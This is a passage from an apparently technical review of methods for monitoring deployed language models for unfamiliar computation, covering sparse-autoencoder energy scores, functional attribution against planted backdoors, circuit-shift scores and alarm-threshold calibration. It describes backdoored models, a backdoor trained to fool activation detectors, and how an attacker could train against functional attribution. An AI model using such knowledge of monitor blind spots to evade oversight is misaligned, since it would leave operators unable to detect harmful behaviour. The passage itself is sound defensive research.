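A count of new features treats a feature that was active twice in 50,000 prompts as completely familiar. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use a graded measure that they call an energy score. For an activation x, which the sparse autoencoder rewrites as x̂, the score is

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σ zᵢ log[(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ]

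The first term measures how badly the dictionary reproduces the activation. It divides the squared error by s, the median error on the dictionary's training data, so a typical activation scores about 1. This term gives the monitor some chance of detecting a concept that the dictionary lacks, because the missing part may show up as error.

The second term adds up the strengths of the active features, giving rarer features more weight. zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which it was active. With natural logarithms, a feature active on one example in 1,000 has a weight of 6.9, one active on a tenth of examples has a weight of 2.2, and one active on half has a weight of 0. Features active on more than half of examples lower the score. An activation with 1.5 times the median error, a one-in-ten feature at strength 2 and a one-in-a-thousand feature at strength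 1 would score 1.5 + 4.4 + 6.9 = 12.8.

The weight is infinite for a feature that was never active in the training examples, so an operator using the score for monitoring would have to set a minimum for pᵢ. The score also compares an input with the dictionary's training data, which for Llama 3.1 8B was a million real chats. To find out what an evaluation missed, the operator would have to calculate the shares from the evaluation prompts instead.

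Suresh and colleagues first tested the approach on a model small enough that they could control all its training data. They trained a 25-million-parameter network on simple stories without typos, then gave it stories with typos, such as swapped letters or a letter replaced by one from a neighbouring key. When every word contained a typo, the number of different features active in a middle-to-late layer rose by nearly 30%. The model read text one character at a time and the typos didn't change the length of the words, so longer inputs didn't cause the increase.

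They then added typos to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. With typos in 5% of words, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The number of active features rose as the researchers added more typos. They describe the extra features as spurious and potentially distracting, but typos could cause both the extra features and the errors without either causing the other. Misspelt words also often split into more tokens, which could add features by making Llama's input longer.

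Accuracy fell much less on a version of the benchmark designed to exclude questions from the training data. Typos in 75% of words lowered accuracy there from 53.7% to 46.3%, while the number of active features rose by about 10%. Part of the larger drop on the original benchmark may therefore come from questions that Llama had memorised but no longer recognised once they contained typos.

The researchers also tested how well their energy score and two alternatives separate clean stories from stories with typos in the small model. The table gives the AUROC for each.

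| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score did best in both conditions, though its lead over Mahalanobis distance was modest. At the lower rate of typos, the two were almost uncorrelated, so a monitor that combined them might do better than either. With typos in 80% of words, an alarm set at two standard deviations above the average for clean text caught 99.8% of the altered stories and flagged 2.3% of the clean ones. At three standard deviations, it caught 88.6% and flagged 0.2%. The best threshold depended on the type and strength of the shift, which an operator won't know in advance.

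The comparison did not include a test that used only the text. A spell checker would probably have separated these stories very well, so the result doesn't show that looking inside the model gives an advantage. The score also doesn't measure harm. Shakespeare, which is harmless but unfamiliar to a model trained only on simple stories, averaged 600, compared with 528 for clean stories and 569 for stories with typos in half the words.

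Jailbreaks are closer to the changes that concern safety researchers. Suresh and colleagues tried to separate jailbreak prompts that worked on Llama from ones that the model refused, using only the number of extra active features. Their detector was right 67.8% of the time, which is better than chance, but it would miss about a third of the successful attacks.

Evidence from images suggests that features can sometimes do better than other internal signals. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) compared each image's active features with the average for its predicted class, and combined the results from several layers. On images with unfamiliar content, their method had an average AUROC of 0.924 with one image classifier, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. With a second classifier, the scores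 were 0.896 and 0.893. Some of the benefit came from using several layers, since a nearest-neighbour score also improved when it used the extra layers.

### Whether the features are real

The typo experiments used the dictionary as a whole, and the results hardly changed when Suresh and colleagues trained three new dictionaries from different random starting points. The individual features usually change between such runs. An operator who only wants an alarm may be able to tolerate these changes, but one who wants to say that deployment activated "regulatory compliance" for the first time needs that feature to correspond to something in the model.

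*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders could recover known features from artificial activations. The activations were built from 3,200 features, and each had 100 entries and combined about 20 features. The researchers gave four types of sparse autoencoder the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The features they found were almost all among the most frequent.

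This is a serious problem for the unseen-feature estimate, which depends entirely on rare features. A feature active on one prompt in 50,000 is well within the range that these dictionaries mostly missed. If a real dictionary has the same weakness, new concepts in deployment may have no feature of their own. They would appear as odd mixtures of common features or as reconstruction error, and the count of new features would stay low.

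The same researchers also tested activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, where nobody knows the true features. They compared normal dictionaries with versions in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. In one version, each feature's direction could move no more than 37 degrees from its random starting direction. These partly random versions scored almost as well as the normal dictionaries on the standard measures.

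- Interpretability. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and another used it to predict which texts would activate the feature. The baselines scored 0.87 and the normal dictionaries 0.90.
- Probing. A classifier had to recognise a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from a single feature. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72.
- Editing. The researchers changed features to alter one fact in the model's output without altering others. The scores were 0.73 and 0.72.

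A clear label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is a real part of the model's computation. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a nameable concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the evaluation methods but don't conclude that sparse autoencoders are useless. With completely frozen directions, the baselines also explained less of the variance than a normal dictionary did, 58% compared with 85%.

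Their approach suggests that an operator can check a monitor by running it twice, once with the normal dictionary and once with a partly random one. If both versions detect known shifts equally well, the alarm may still be useful, but the operator has no evidence that the learned concepts contribute to it.

### Old features on new inputs

Even a feature that works well on the evaluation can mislead on unfamiliar inputs. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why mathematically. In the simplest sparse autoencoders, a feature is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, even though the training data may occupy only a small part of that side.

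Suppose a feature for tax questions is active whenever some measurement of the activation exceeds 3, and every tax question in the evaluation measured between 3 and 5. A new kind of prompt that measures 40 would activate the same feature, so the concept would count as covered even though the activation is unlike any in the evaluation. Recording the range of each feature's strength, as Ma and colleagues did for neurons, would show the difference. The energy score would probably rise too, because it multiplies each feature's weight by its strength.

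One feature can also cover several unrelated concepts. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active for both tigers and cars. If the evaluation included only tigers, deployment traffic about cars would activate no new feature. Some sparse autoencoders also keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. A relevant feature can then drop out because others are stronger, so its absence doesn't show that the concept is absent. This limit also caps the total number of active features, which is why Suresh and colleagues used only dictionaries without such a limit.

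Zhang and colleagues show that a combination of features can identify a concept more precisely than any one of them. Tracking combinations might also help with the model that approves any invoice containing "as agreed last spring". The evaluation may well have activated features for earlier agreements, spring and approving an invoice, but never all three together. However, a dictionary of 45,000 features has about a billion possible pairs, and ordinary prompts would constantly activate pairs that the evaluation never did. Almost all of these new pairs would have no effect on the model's answer. To pick out the few that do, a monitor has to identify which features led to the approval.

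## Testing whether trusted examples account for an output

A monitor can check whether a new approval depends on the same parameters as approvals the operator already trusts. This avoids tracing the features behind every approval, which would take far too much work. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and each output is much more sensitive to some of them than to others. To run the check, the monitor makes many tiny random changes to the parameters. If the changes that make the new approval less likely also make the trusted ones less likely, the approvals probably share a mechanism. If the new approval responds to changes that don't affect the trusted ones, it probably comes from a different mechanism.

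Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani built a detector on this idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. It adapts influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to measure how much one data point affects a fitted model. The classical formula for the influence of a training example z on some behaviour φ is

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The loss ℓ(z) is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the right output for z, so it is low when the model is confident and correct. The gradients ∇ℓ(z) and ∇φ measure how the loss and the behaviour respond to a small change in each parameter, and the matrix H measures how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction.

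For neural networks, H generally has no inverse, and approximating one takes a lot of computation. Instead of using the formula, a newer version samples many slightly different copies of the model and measures whether the loss on z and the behaviour vary together. To use this for monitoring, Lyons Keenan and colleagues compare the new output with a trusted set instead of the training data, which the defender may not have. They also measure the loss on the model's own output instead of on the correct answer, which may be unknown in deployment.

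### From small changes to a score

The detector works in five steps.

1. Split the trusted data. One part guides the changes to the parameters, and the other serves for comparison.
2. Change the parameters. Starting from the trained values, the program takes a long series of small steps. Each step combines random noise, a pull towards low loss on the first part of the trusted data, and a pull back towards the trained values. The model wanders a little but keeps working on normal inputs.
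3. Record the losses. After each step, the program calculates the loss on every comparison example and on the new input. In each case it uses the output that the unchanged model gave.
4. Correlate them. After 1,000 steps, each input has a sequence of 1,000 losses. The program calculates the correlation between the new input's sequence and that of each comparison example.
5. Average the correlations, and flag the output if the average is too low.

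The score for an input x is therefore

score(x) = average over trusted z of corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

where w runs over the changed versions of the model and ŷ is the unchanged model's output for x. The researchers use correlation instead of covariance because the losses on anomalous outputs tend to swing more widely. A wide swing can produce a large covariance even when two losses are only weakly related.

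A toy case shows how the score behaves. Suppose the program changes only two parameters, a and b, independently of each other, and every trusted loss moves in proportion to a. An output whose loss depends only on a has a correlation of 1 with the trusted losses, and one that depends only on b has a correlation of 0. If the loss moves with a + b, the correlation is

σₐ / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)

where σₐ and σ_b are the standard deviations of the two parameters. This gives 0.71 if both vary equally and 0.45 if the variance of b is four times that of a. In general, the correlation is the square root of the share of the loss's variance that comes from familiar parameters. An output with 90% familiar variance still has a correlation of 0.95, so a small amount of new computation barely lowers the score.

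In the invoice example, a might control the check for a purchase order, and b might control the response to "as agreed last spring". If an invoice has no purchase order and the phrase alone leads to the approval, the score should be close to 0. If the invoice is valid and both the purchase order and the phrase contribute, the score should be in between. The monitor would then detect a harmful approval more easily than a correct one that the model made partly for the wrong reason.

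### Sharp and flat directions

The parameter b may vary more than a because of the pull towards low trusted loss. Changing a raises that loss, so the program keeps a close to its trained value. Changing b has no effect on it, so b can drift further. Directions in which the trusted loss curves steeply are called sharp, and those in which it hardly changes are called flat. In a simplified analysis, the variance along a direction with curvature λ is

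1 / (βλ + γ)

where β is the strength of the pull towards low loss and γ the strength of the pull back to the trained values. If γ is 1 and βλ is 3 for a and 0 for b, the variances are ¼ and 1, which is the four-to-one ratio in the toy case.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to lie mostly in flat directions, because building it along sharp directions would damage the model's normal performance, and ordinary tests would probably reveal that. Normal outputs depend more on the sharp directions, so the losses on normal and anomalous outputs should change separately.

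They checked this in a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough that they could calculate its full curvature. They trained it to recognise digits, then added a backdoor that made it classify images with a faint noise pattern as zero. For normal images, 208 directions held 90% of the gradient's squared length. For images with the noise pattern, it took 1,605, so their gradients spread much further into the flat directions. But the separation was far from complete. In theory, detection works only if a certain quantity exceeds 1, and in this network it was 1.15.

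The theory also rests on an approximation that, as the researchers acknowledge, does not strictly hold for real neural networks. Another problem arises if the trained parameters exactly minimise the total trusted loss, because the gradients of the individual trusted losses then sum to zero. The average covariance between those losses and any output is therefore zero to a first approximation, whether or not the output is normal. The score can still work in practice, because the model never trained on the trusted examples and because larger changes to the parameters raise many losses at once, but the evidence for the method has to come mainly from experiments.

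### Backdoors as test cases

Researchers can't reliably obtain models that spontaneously reason deceptively, so they use backdoors as a substitute. They can tell from the trigger which test inputs activate the abnormal mechanism, and they need those labels to calculate a detector's power or AUROC.

The image tests used BackdoorBench, a public collection of classifiers with planted backdoors. They covered seven kinds of attack and four sets of images, and in the main comparison the attacker had altered 5% of the training images. The researchers measured each defence by

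defence score = (reduction in attack success − loss of accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2

A defence that cuts attack success from 100% to 5% and lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points scores (0.95 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.96. Doing nothing scores 0.5, so useful defences score between 0.5 and 1. The best version of functional attribution that judges images one at a time averaged 0.93. The best of seven existing defences, STRIP, averaged 0.83. It blends each image with others and measures how much the predictions vary.

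Despite these averages, two of the three single-image versions scored 0.5 against one attack on the most varied set of images, no better than having no defence. The researchers also chose each alarm threshold to give the highest defence score, which requires knowing which test images contain the trigger. STRIP had the same advantage, so the comparison with it is fair, but the results for five of the other defences came from a public leaderboard with default settings. An operator who must set the threshold from trusted images alone should expect a score below 0.93.

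Detection was much weaker when the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training images. Functional attribution scored 0.63 and the best existing defence 0.59. Weak backdoors may explain part of the drop, since no defence can remove more attack success than the backdoor had. A backdoor that works 30% of the time limits even a perfect detector to a score of 0.65. But functional attribution's lead over the best existing defence also shrank, from 0.10 to 0.04.

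For language models, Lyons Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to answer ordinary requests normally and to reply to triggered ones with a fixed hostile sentence. They compared their method with four detectors that use activations, and the table gives the AUROC.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
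|---|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| The same tag, after 4,096 examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography of a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A tag, with activations trained to look normal | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

With the simple tag in Llama 3.1 8B, functional attribution scored between 0.987 and 0.992. The software-engineer trigger is the hardest for a distance score, probably because every prompt began with a biography and the biographies differed in many harmless ways. The model had to infer the user's job, which was only one of many things that varied in its activations.

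But these results don't show that the detector detected a new mechanism. Every triggered response in the test was the same hostile sentence, and the researchers had excluded cases where the trigger failed or a normal prompt produced the sentence. Searching for that sentence would therefore have scored a perfect 1.0, just as searching for "Alice" would have in EleutherAI's first experiments. The detector measures the loss on the response, so an unusual response could lower the correlation by itself. A useful control would add harmless prompts that call for the same sentence, such as a request to translate it from German. The image tests are stronger in this respect, because triggered images receive a label that many trusted images also have.

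### When both mechanisms give the same kind of answer

The models trained to follow either Alice's correct rule or Bob's faulty one avoid this problem, because both rules produce "True" or "False". Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested their detector on the addition task, using a trusted set containing only Alice's examples. The detector separated Bob's examples from Alice's perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0.

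This was an easy version of the test because it used one name for each rule, as EleutherAI's flawed first experiments did. The test questions were also no harder than the trusted ones, and EleutherAI's activation detectors had also done very well on arithmetic. Nobody has yet reported how functional attribution performs with varied names or on the population and review questions where the activation detectors failed with Llama.

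The perfect score also came from a batch version of the method, which correlates the test inputs with one another as well as with the trusted set. It places inputs with similar loss sequences close together on a map and measures each input's distance from its nearest trusted neighbours. The batch version raised the average defence score on the image backdoors from 0.93 to 0.97. As with EleutherAI's batch method, the gain probably depends on having many anomalous inputs that share a mechanism.

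The map could be more useful after an alarm, when an operator could use it to check whether a hundred flagged outputs have one cause or several. When the researchers trained one language model with two backdoors, the outputs from each formed a separate cluster, away from the normal ones. But each backdoor produced a different fixed sentence, so the clusters may reflect the wording of the responses.

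### Unfamiliar but harmless inputs

Functional attribution is promising mainly because it could avoid flagging harmless changes in input. If a model adds numbers in Italian with the same parameters it uses in English, small changes to those parameters should affect both answers similarly, even if the activations differ. Functional attribution should therefore not flag the Italian prompt, though a distance score might.

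The experiments don't test this. An appendix covers unfamiliar images, but only to see whether the method can detect them. The researchers adjusted the method to measure how far the model's probabilities for all labels shift, because unfamiliar images often produce no single confident label. For a classifier trained on ten kinds of object, the single-image version had an AUROC of 0.865 on unfamiliar images similar to the training data and 0.904 on very different ones. A nearest-neighbour score on activations reached 0.906 and 0.930. Functional attribution was therefore no better at detecting new inputs than a method that takes less compute. This matters little if the aim is to detect new computation.

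Functional attribution, however, also gave many unfamiliar images low scores, so an alarm may come from a new kind of input as well as from a trigger. These images showed things the classifier had no label for, so its usual mechanisms could not have handled them correctly. Functional attribution has not been tested on inputs that look new but that the model handles in its usual way, such as Feng and colleagues' harmless Swahili conversations, so nobody knows whether it raises fewer false alarms than a distance score when traffic changes.

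### What the trusted set has to contain

Averaging over the trusted set gives lower scores to normal mechanisms that are less common. In the earlier example, 70% of trusted approvals rest on a purchase order and 29.5% on a standing contract. If each reason used entirely separate parameters, a new approval based on a purchase order would have an average correlation of 0.70, while one based on a contract would have only 0.295.

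For images, the researchers reduce this problem by averaging within each class and taking the highest average, since a picture of an aeroplane only needs to resemble other aeroplanes. Conversations have no such classes, and the language-model tests used the plain average. An operator could group the trusted examples by task or by known reason for the answer. Contract approvals would then match their own group fully. The minimum group size would play much the same role as Christiano's tolerance ε. A low minimum allows outputs with rare but legitimate reasons to pass, but it also allows bad outputs to pass if they resemble a few bad examples in the trusted set.

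Bad examples in the trusted set can make detection worse. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues made triggered images 5% of the trusted set for one backdoored classifier, the AUROC of the class-based version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. The AUROC of the plain average fell less, from 0.984 to 0.931, perhaps because the triggered images were concentrated in one class. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect.

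Checking the answers would not keep such examples out, because the model is right to approve a valid invoice that contains the trigger phrase. The operator would have to establish that the model produced each trusted output in the normal way, which is the same problem the detector is meant to solve. An operator can reduce the risk by using data from several independent sources or leaving out examples with unusual features, but both steps rely on guesses about where a trigger might come from.

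The comparison set doesn't need to be very large. On one image backdoor, 50 images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, and using more than 250 brought little improvement. But the method also needs trusted data to guide the changes to the parameters. The language-model tests used 4,096 clean examples for this, in addition to 313 for comparison.

### Cost and attackers

Functional attribution must run the model on each input once for every changed version of the parameters. With 1,000 versions, this took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, it took about 26 seconds. At that rate, a service with a million prompts a day would need about 300 H100s running constantly to check them all.

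On an image model, 250 versions worked almost as well as 1,750. If the same were true of Llama, the service would need about 75 chips. Later inputs also have to go through the same changed versions as the trusted examples, so an operator would have to store those versions, recreate them or collect inputs into batches. If every parameter changes, storing 1,000 versions of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 terabytes at 16-bit precision. The method is therefore more practical as a second check on outputs already flagged by a monitor that needs less compute, as the researchers suggest.

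*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* shows that functional attribution detected the disguised backdoor, which was trained to fool Mahalanobis distance. No experiment used a backdoor trained to fool functional attribution itself, so the evidence doesn't fully support the plain-language summary's claim that the method works "without making assumptions attackers can game". An attacker who knows the method could penalise low correlations during training, so that the losses on triggered outputs move with the losses on normal ones. If the argument about flat directions is right, this would damage normal performance, but nobody has measured how much.

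Backdoors may also be easier to separate from normal behaviour than the mechanisms that matter most in practice. The researchers added the backdoor to these language models by fine-tuning them after they already worked, and the hostile reply had little in common with normal behaviour. Mechanisms that develop during ordinary training can share most of their parts, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's do for short and longer calculations. In the toy case, an output from mechanisms that overlap this much depends on a + b, with a large share for a, so its score could easily fall within the normal range.

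### Scores based on circuits

Another group of methods compares circuits between familiar and unfamiliar data. They mainly aim to predict errors, so they count an approval that is correct for the wrong reason as a success. In *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) motivate such work by arguing that most studies of why models fail on new samples examine changes in data, representations or outputs, and reveal little about how the model's internal decision mechanism changes.

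Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, use circuits to predict which of several image classifiers will cope best with a new distribution ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution). For each classifier, they extract one circuit per class in each of two domains, such as photographs and sketches, and measure how similar the circuits are on a scale from 0 to 1. With c classes and S_ij as the similarity between class i's circuit in one domain and class j's in the other, the circuit alignment score is

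(1/c) Σᵢ S_ii − (1/(c(c − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} S_ij

Suppose the circuits for dogs in photographs and dogs in sketches have a similarity of 0.8, and the two circuits for houses have a similarity of 0.6, for an average of 0.7. If the similarities between dog and house circuits are 0.3 and 0.1, for an average of 0.2, the score is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The score falls if the circuit for a class changes between domains or if the circuits for different classes become more alike.

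Across 48 classifiers, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy in a domain left out of training. The best of three measures that compare activations reached 0.58. This is good evidence that circuit similarity helps predict errors, even though different circuits can compute the same thing. The score ranks models before deployment, but it doesn't show which inputs a model will get wrong or whether a correct answer came from a new mechanism.

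A circuit can also be used to score individual inputs. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trains a small add-on to a language model so that a behaviour runs through fewer connections. The procedure removes the least important connections, trains the add-on to reproduce the original model's outputs through the rest, and repeats while performance holds up. Senthil Kumar then ran the resulting circuit alone and calculated its margin, which is how strongly it favours the correct answer over the alternatives. Low margins identified the original model's errors with a median AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for an ordinary circuit with the same number of connections.

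The comparison covered 11 combinations of model and task, but only two tasks, subject-verb agreement and continuing repeated words. An ordinary full-size circuit did even better, with a median of 0.981, but needed up to 500 times as many connections. More importantly, calculating the margin requires the correct answer. An operator who has that answer can compare it directly with the model's output, and the original model's own margin would score a perfect 1.0. The result shows that a small circuit can reproduce the model's successes and failures quite well. To warn of errors in deployment, the margin would have to compare the model's chosen answer with its second choice, much like the uncertainty measure that de Varda and colleagues found hard to beat in arithmetic.

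In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) come closest to monitoring deployment traffic. They study vision transformers, image models with the same basic design as language models. Their circuit shift score measures the distance between a circuit extracted from familiar images and one extracted from new images, and can be computed without knowing the correct answers. On average, the score's correlation with accuracy was 34.1% better than that of existing measures, such as the model's confidence.

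The supplement to *Inside-Out* describes several ways to measure the distance. One counts the connections that two pruned circuits share, so chance differences in which connections survive pruning can affect the result. Others compare the estimated importance of every connection in the model, so they don't depend on a cutoff. The tests covered 80 sets of shifted images, including tissue slides from other hospitals, satellite pictures from other regions and years, and photographs with added blur, snow or frost.

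The score is computed over a window of inputs and is meant to track changes in accuracy. An operator could use it to detect that the model is failing on slides from a new hospital. Like other tests on windows of inputs, it would probably miss a single invoice containing a trigger.

Circuits also vary with the examples used to extract them, which could cause false alarms. *Certified Circuits* offers a partial remedy. It extracts a circuit from many random subsets of the examples and keeps only the components that appear in more than a set share of the runs, τ. If each example drops out of a subset with probability p, the choice of components provably stays the same after up to

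⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋

additions, removals or replacements of examples. With τ and p both at 0.9, that is four. The guarantee helps against a few odd examples in the evaluation. It doesn't cover a comparison with deployment, where every example is different, so an operator still has to measure how far circuits differ between two ordinary windows.

Peng and colleagues set their alarm threshold using artificially altered images, with alterations including cartoon effects, fog and random noise. Some of the alterations, such as snow and frost, also appear among the test shifts, so a threshold set this way may work less well on changes that nobody thought to imitate.

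## Setting thresholds and comparing power and false alarms

An alarm threshold depends on what the operator counts as normal. The null hypothesis of a two-sample test is that evaluation and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. This is false from the first day of use, because evaluations consist largely of exam-style items and users write chat messages. With enough traffic, any test of equality will reject it.

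Suppose 50% of evaluation prompts and 52% of deployment prompts fall below the same value in one dimension of their embeddings, a difference too small to matter. With 1,000 prompts on each side, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level raises an alarm at a gap of 6.1 percentage points, but with 100,000 it does so at 0.6. The test will usually miss the difference in the smaller sample and almost always find it in the larger one, so the alarm mostly depends on how much traffic the service received.

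### Choosing what counts as no change

One remedy is to set a tolerance, δ, and change the null hypothesis from "no difference" to "no difference larger than δ". With δ at 0.05 and 100,000 prompts on each side, the observed gap must exceed about 0.056 to raise an alarm, and more traffic no longer guarantees one.

Choosing δ is hard because the distance between two sets of prompts poorly predicts harm. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned models on one slice of real traffic and compared their answers with those of comparison models trained on the slice that supplied the test prompts. When the slices came from different periods, with an average similarity of 0.54, the models lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. When the slices came from different kinds of user, the average similarity was slightly higher, at 0.61, yet the models lost 87% and won 2%. Part of this contrast arises because the comparison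 models in the test over time also trained on earlier months, so the two models had more in common.

If some correct answers are available, the operator can set a limit on the error rate instead. The running test in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* raises an alarm only when the evidence shows that risk has passed a set limit. In a question-answering experiment, the true risk passed the limit at step 280, and the test raised an alarm at about step 500. The false alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout.

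The other remedy is to compare each new week with ordinary week-to-week variation. The operator measures the distance between the evaluation set and each of many normal weeks, and raises an alarm only when a new week lies farther away than nearly all of them. If the threshold is the largest distance among 52 past weeks, a new ordinary week has a 1 in 53 chance of exceeding it, or about one false alarm a year. Establishing a threshold with a weekly false alarm rate of 0.1% would take about 19 years of records. The number of normal examples also limits the false alarm rates that can be established for single inputs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives no detection rate at 1% false alarms for any test set with fewer than 100 normal examples.

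This baseline, like a comparison with recent traffic, detects only later changes. If a tenth of users request contract summaries from the first day and the evaluation included no such requests, the monitor never raises an alarm about them, so the operator has to review that gap separately.

### Calibrating on the right traffic

Calibration has to use the same kind of comparison as the monitor, with the same sample sizes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a monitor that compares the average embedding of a recent window with the average of a validation set. For sample sizes n and m, the variance of the difference is proportional to 1/n + 1/m. With 1,000 validation examples and windows of 200, this sum is 0.006. An operator who calibrates by comparing two halves of the validation set gets 1/500 + 1/500, or 0.004, so the threshold is too low. In a single dimension, a threshold meant to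 give 5% false alarms would give 11%.

Conventional thresholds can ignore sample size. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on income records whose distribution never changed. One monitor used the population stability index, which compares histograms and is common in credit scoring, with its usual alarm level of 0.2. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. With ten bins, a large reference set and 50 records, chance alone gives an index of about 9/50, or 0.18, which is close to the alarm level in every column. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose threshold adjusts for sample size, raised alarms on an average of 0.4 days or fewer. Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms, but the detailed counts for batches of up to 500 are identical with and without it.

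Calibration traffic also needs to be as varied as real traffic. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) monitored the scores of models that label prompts safe or unsafe. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had a false alarm rate of 4.3% on homogeneous harmless prompts. The rate rose to 23.4% on a mixture of harmless prompts that included code, creative writing and long conversations. Recalibrating on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

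Thresholds may also fail to carry over from one model to another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes rules for detecting drift in long dialogues, developed on GPT-4o mini and applied unchanged to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. On Llama, one rule raised alarms in 11 of 18 dialogues with drift and 6 of 12 without it. On Gemma, it raised alarms in 16 of 18 with drift and 3 of 12 without it. In a separate test with thresholds strictly calibrated to 5% false alarms, no configuration detected more than 6.7% of the changes. An operator who replaces the monitored model should expect to recalibrate and to check power as well as false alarms.

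### Alarms on single inputs

Suppose a service receives a million inputs, 100 of which set off a new computation. A monitor detects 90% of those and has a false alarm rate of 1%.

- True alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is true. At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would need about 840 hours to get through them.

A monitor that detects 90% of novel inputs at a 1% false alarm rate is very good. If the scores for normal and novel inputs both follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, this performance corresponds to an AUROC of 0.995. Under the same assumptions, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90, which is better than many results in the previous sections, would detect only 30% of novel inputs at that false alarm rate.

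The calculation is easier to adapt in terms of odds, the form that *Agentic Security* (2026) uses for automated security testing:

odds that an alarm is true = (odds that an input is novel) × (power / false alarm rate)

Here the odds that an alarm is true are 1/9,999 × 90, or about 0.009. For half of the alarms to be true, power would have to be about 10,000 times the false alarm rate. The operator could reach that ratio by raising the threshold, but under the same assumptions power would fall from 90% to about 36%. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes this trade-off for systems that search populations for rare targets. Stricter matching removes false alarms quickly, but beyond some point it also loses true targets, so the share of correct alarms improves more slowly than it would if power stayed fixed.

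A slower check on the flagged inputs preserves more power. If it has 95% power and a 1% false alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the monitor's, it leaves about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones. Functional attribution could be used for this check. For Llama 3.1 8B, running it on only the 10,089 flagged inputs would occupy about three H100 chips for a day, compared with about 300 for every input. The 1% rate is an assumption, because the published experiments do not measure functional attribution's false alarm rate on harmless inputs that another monitor has flagged.

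### Why the two stages may share mistakes

The slower check's errors are probably not independent of the monitor's. The harmless inputs that the monitor flags are the strangest of the day, such as messages in rare languages, so the slower check is more likely to flag them than other harmless inputs. Suppose the check repeats the monitor's mistake on a tenth of them and its errors on the rest are independent. Then about 1,090 false alarms remain, and only 7% of alarms are true.

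*Agentic Security* makes the same point with a parameter for how often the check copies the monitor's errors. A check that always copies them adds nothing, and using the same underlying model for both, with different prompts, comes close to that. Using different models helps less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

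Internal signals may have an advantage when detectors are combined, even if they are no more accurate by themselves. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares separate classifier models with a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the model they protect. The probe's errors were more independent of a separate classifier's errors than those of two separate classifiers were of each other. But these detectors were trained on labelled examples to detect harmful content. Two novelty scores could still both raise a false alarm whenever harmless traffic is new.

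To test whether the two stages err independently, the operator can label a sample of flagged inputs and measure the slower check's false alarm rate on them. Kramár and colleagues similarly test probes for cyberattack requests by measuring false alarms on random traffic separately from false alarms on "hard negatives", harmless prompts that are easily mistaken for harmful ones. Checking whether the two stages agree can't establish independence. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that consistent shared errors produce no disagreement, so methods that infer error rates from agreement fail.

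The rule for sending inputs to the slower check also has to suit rare events. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) proposes sending the inputs whose probe scores are nearest the median, because these are the uncertain cases. That makes sense when both kinds of input are common. If only one input in 10,000 is novel, the median input is ordinary, and the monitor should send the highest-scoring inputs instead.

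### Alarms on windows

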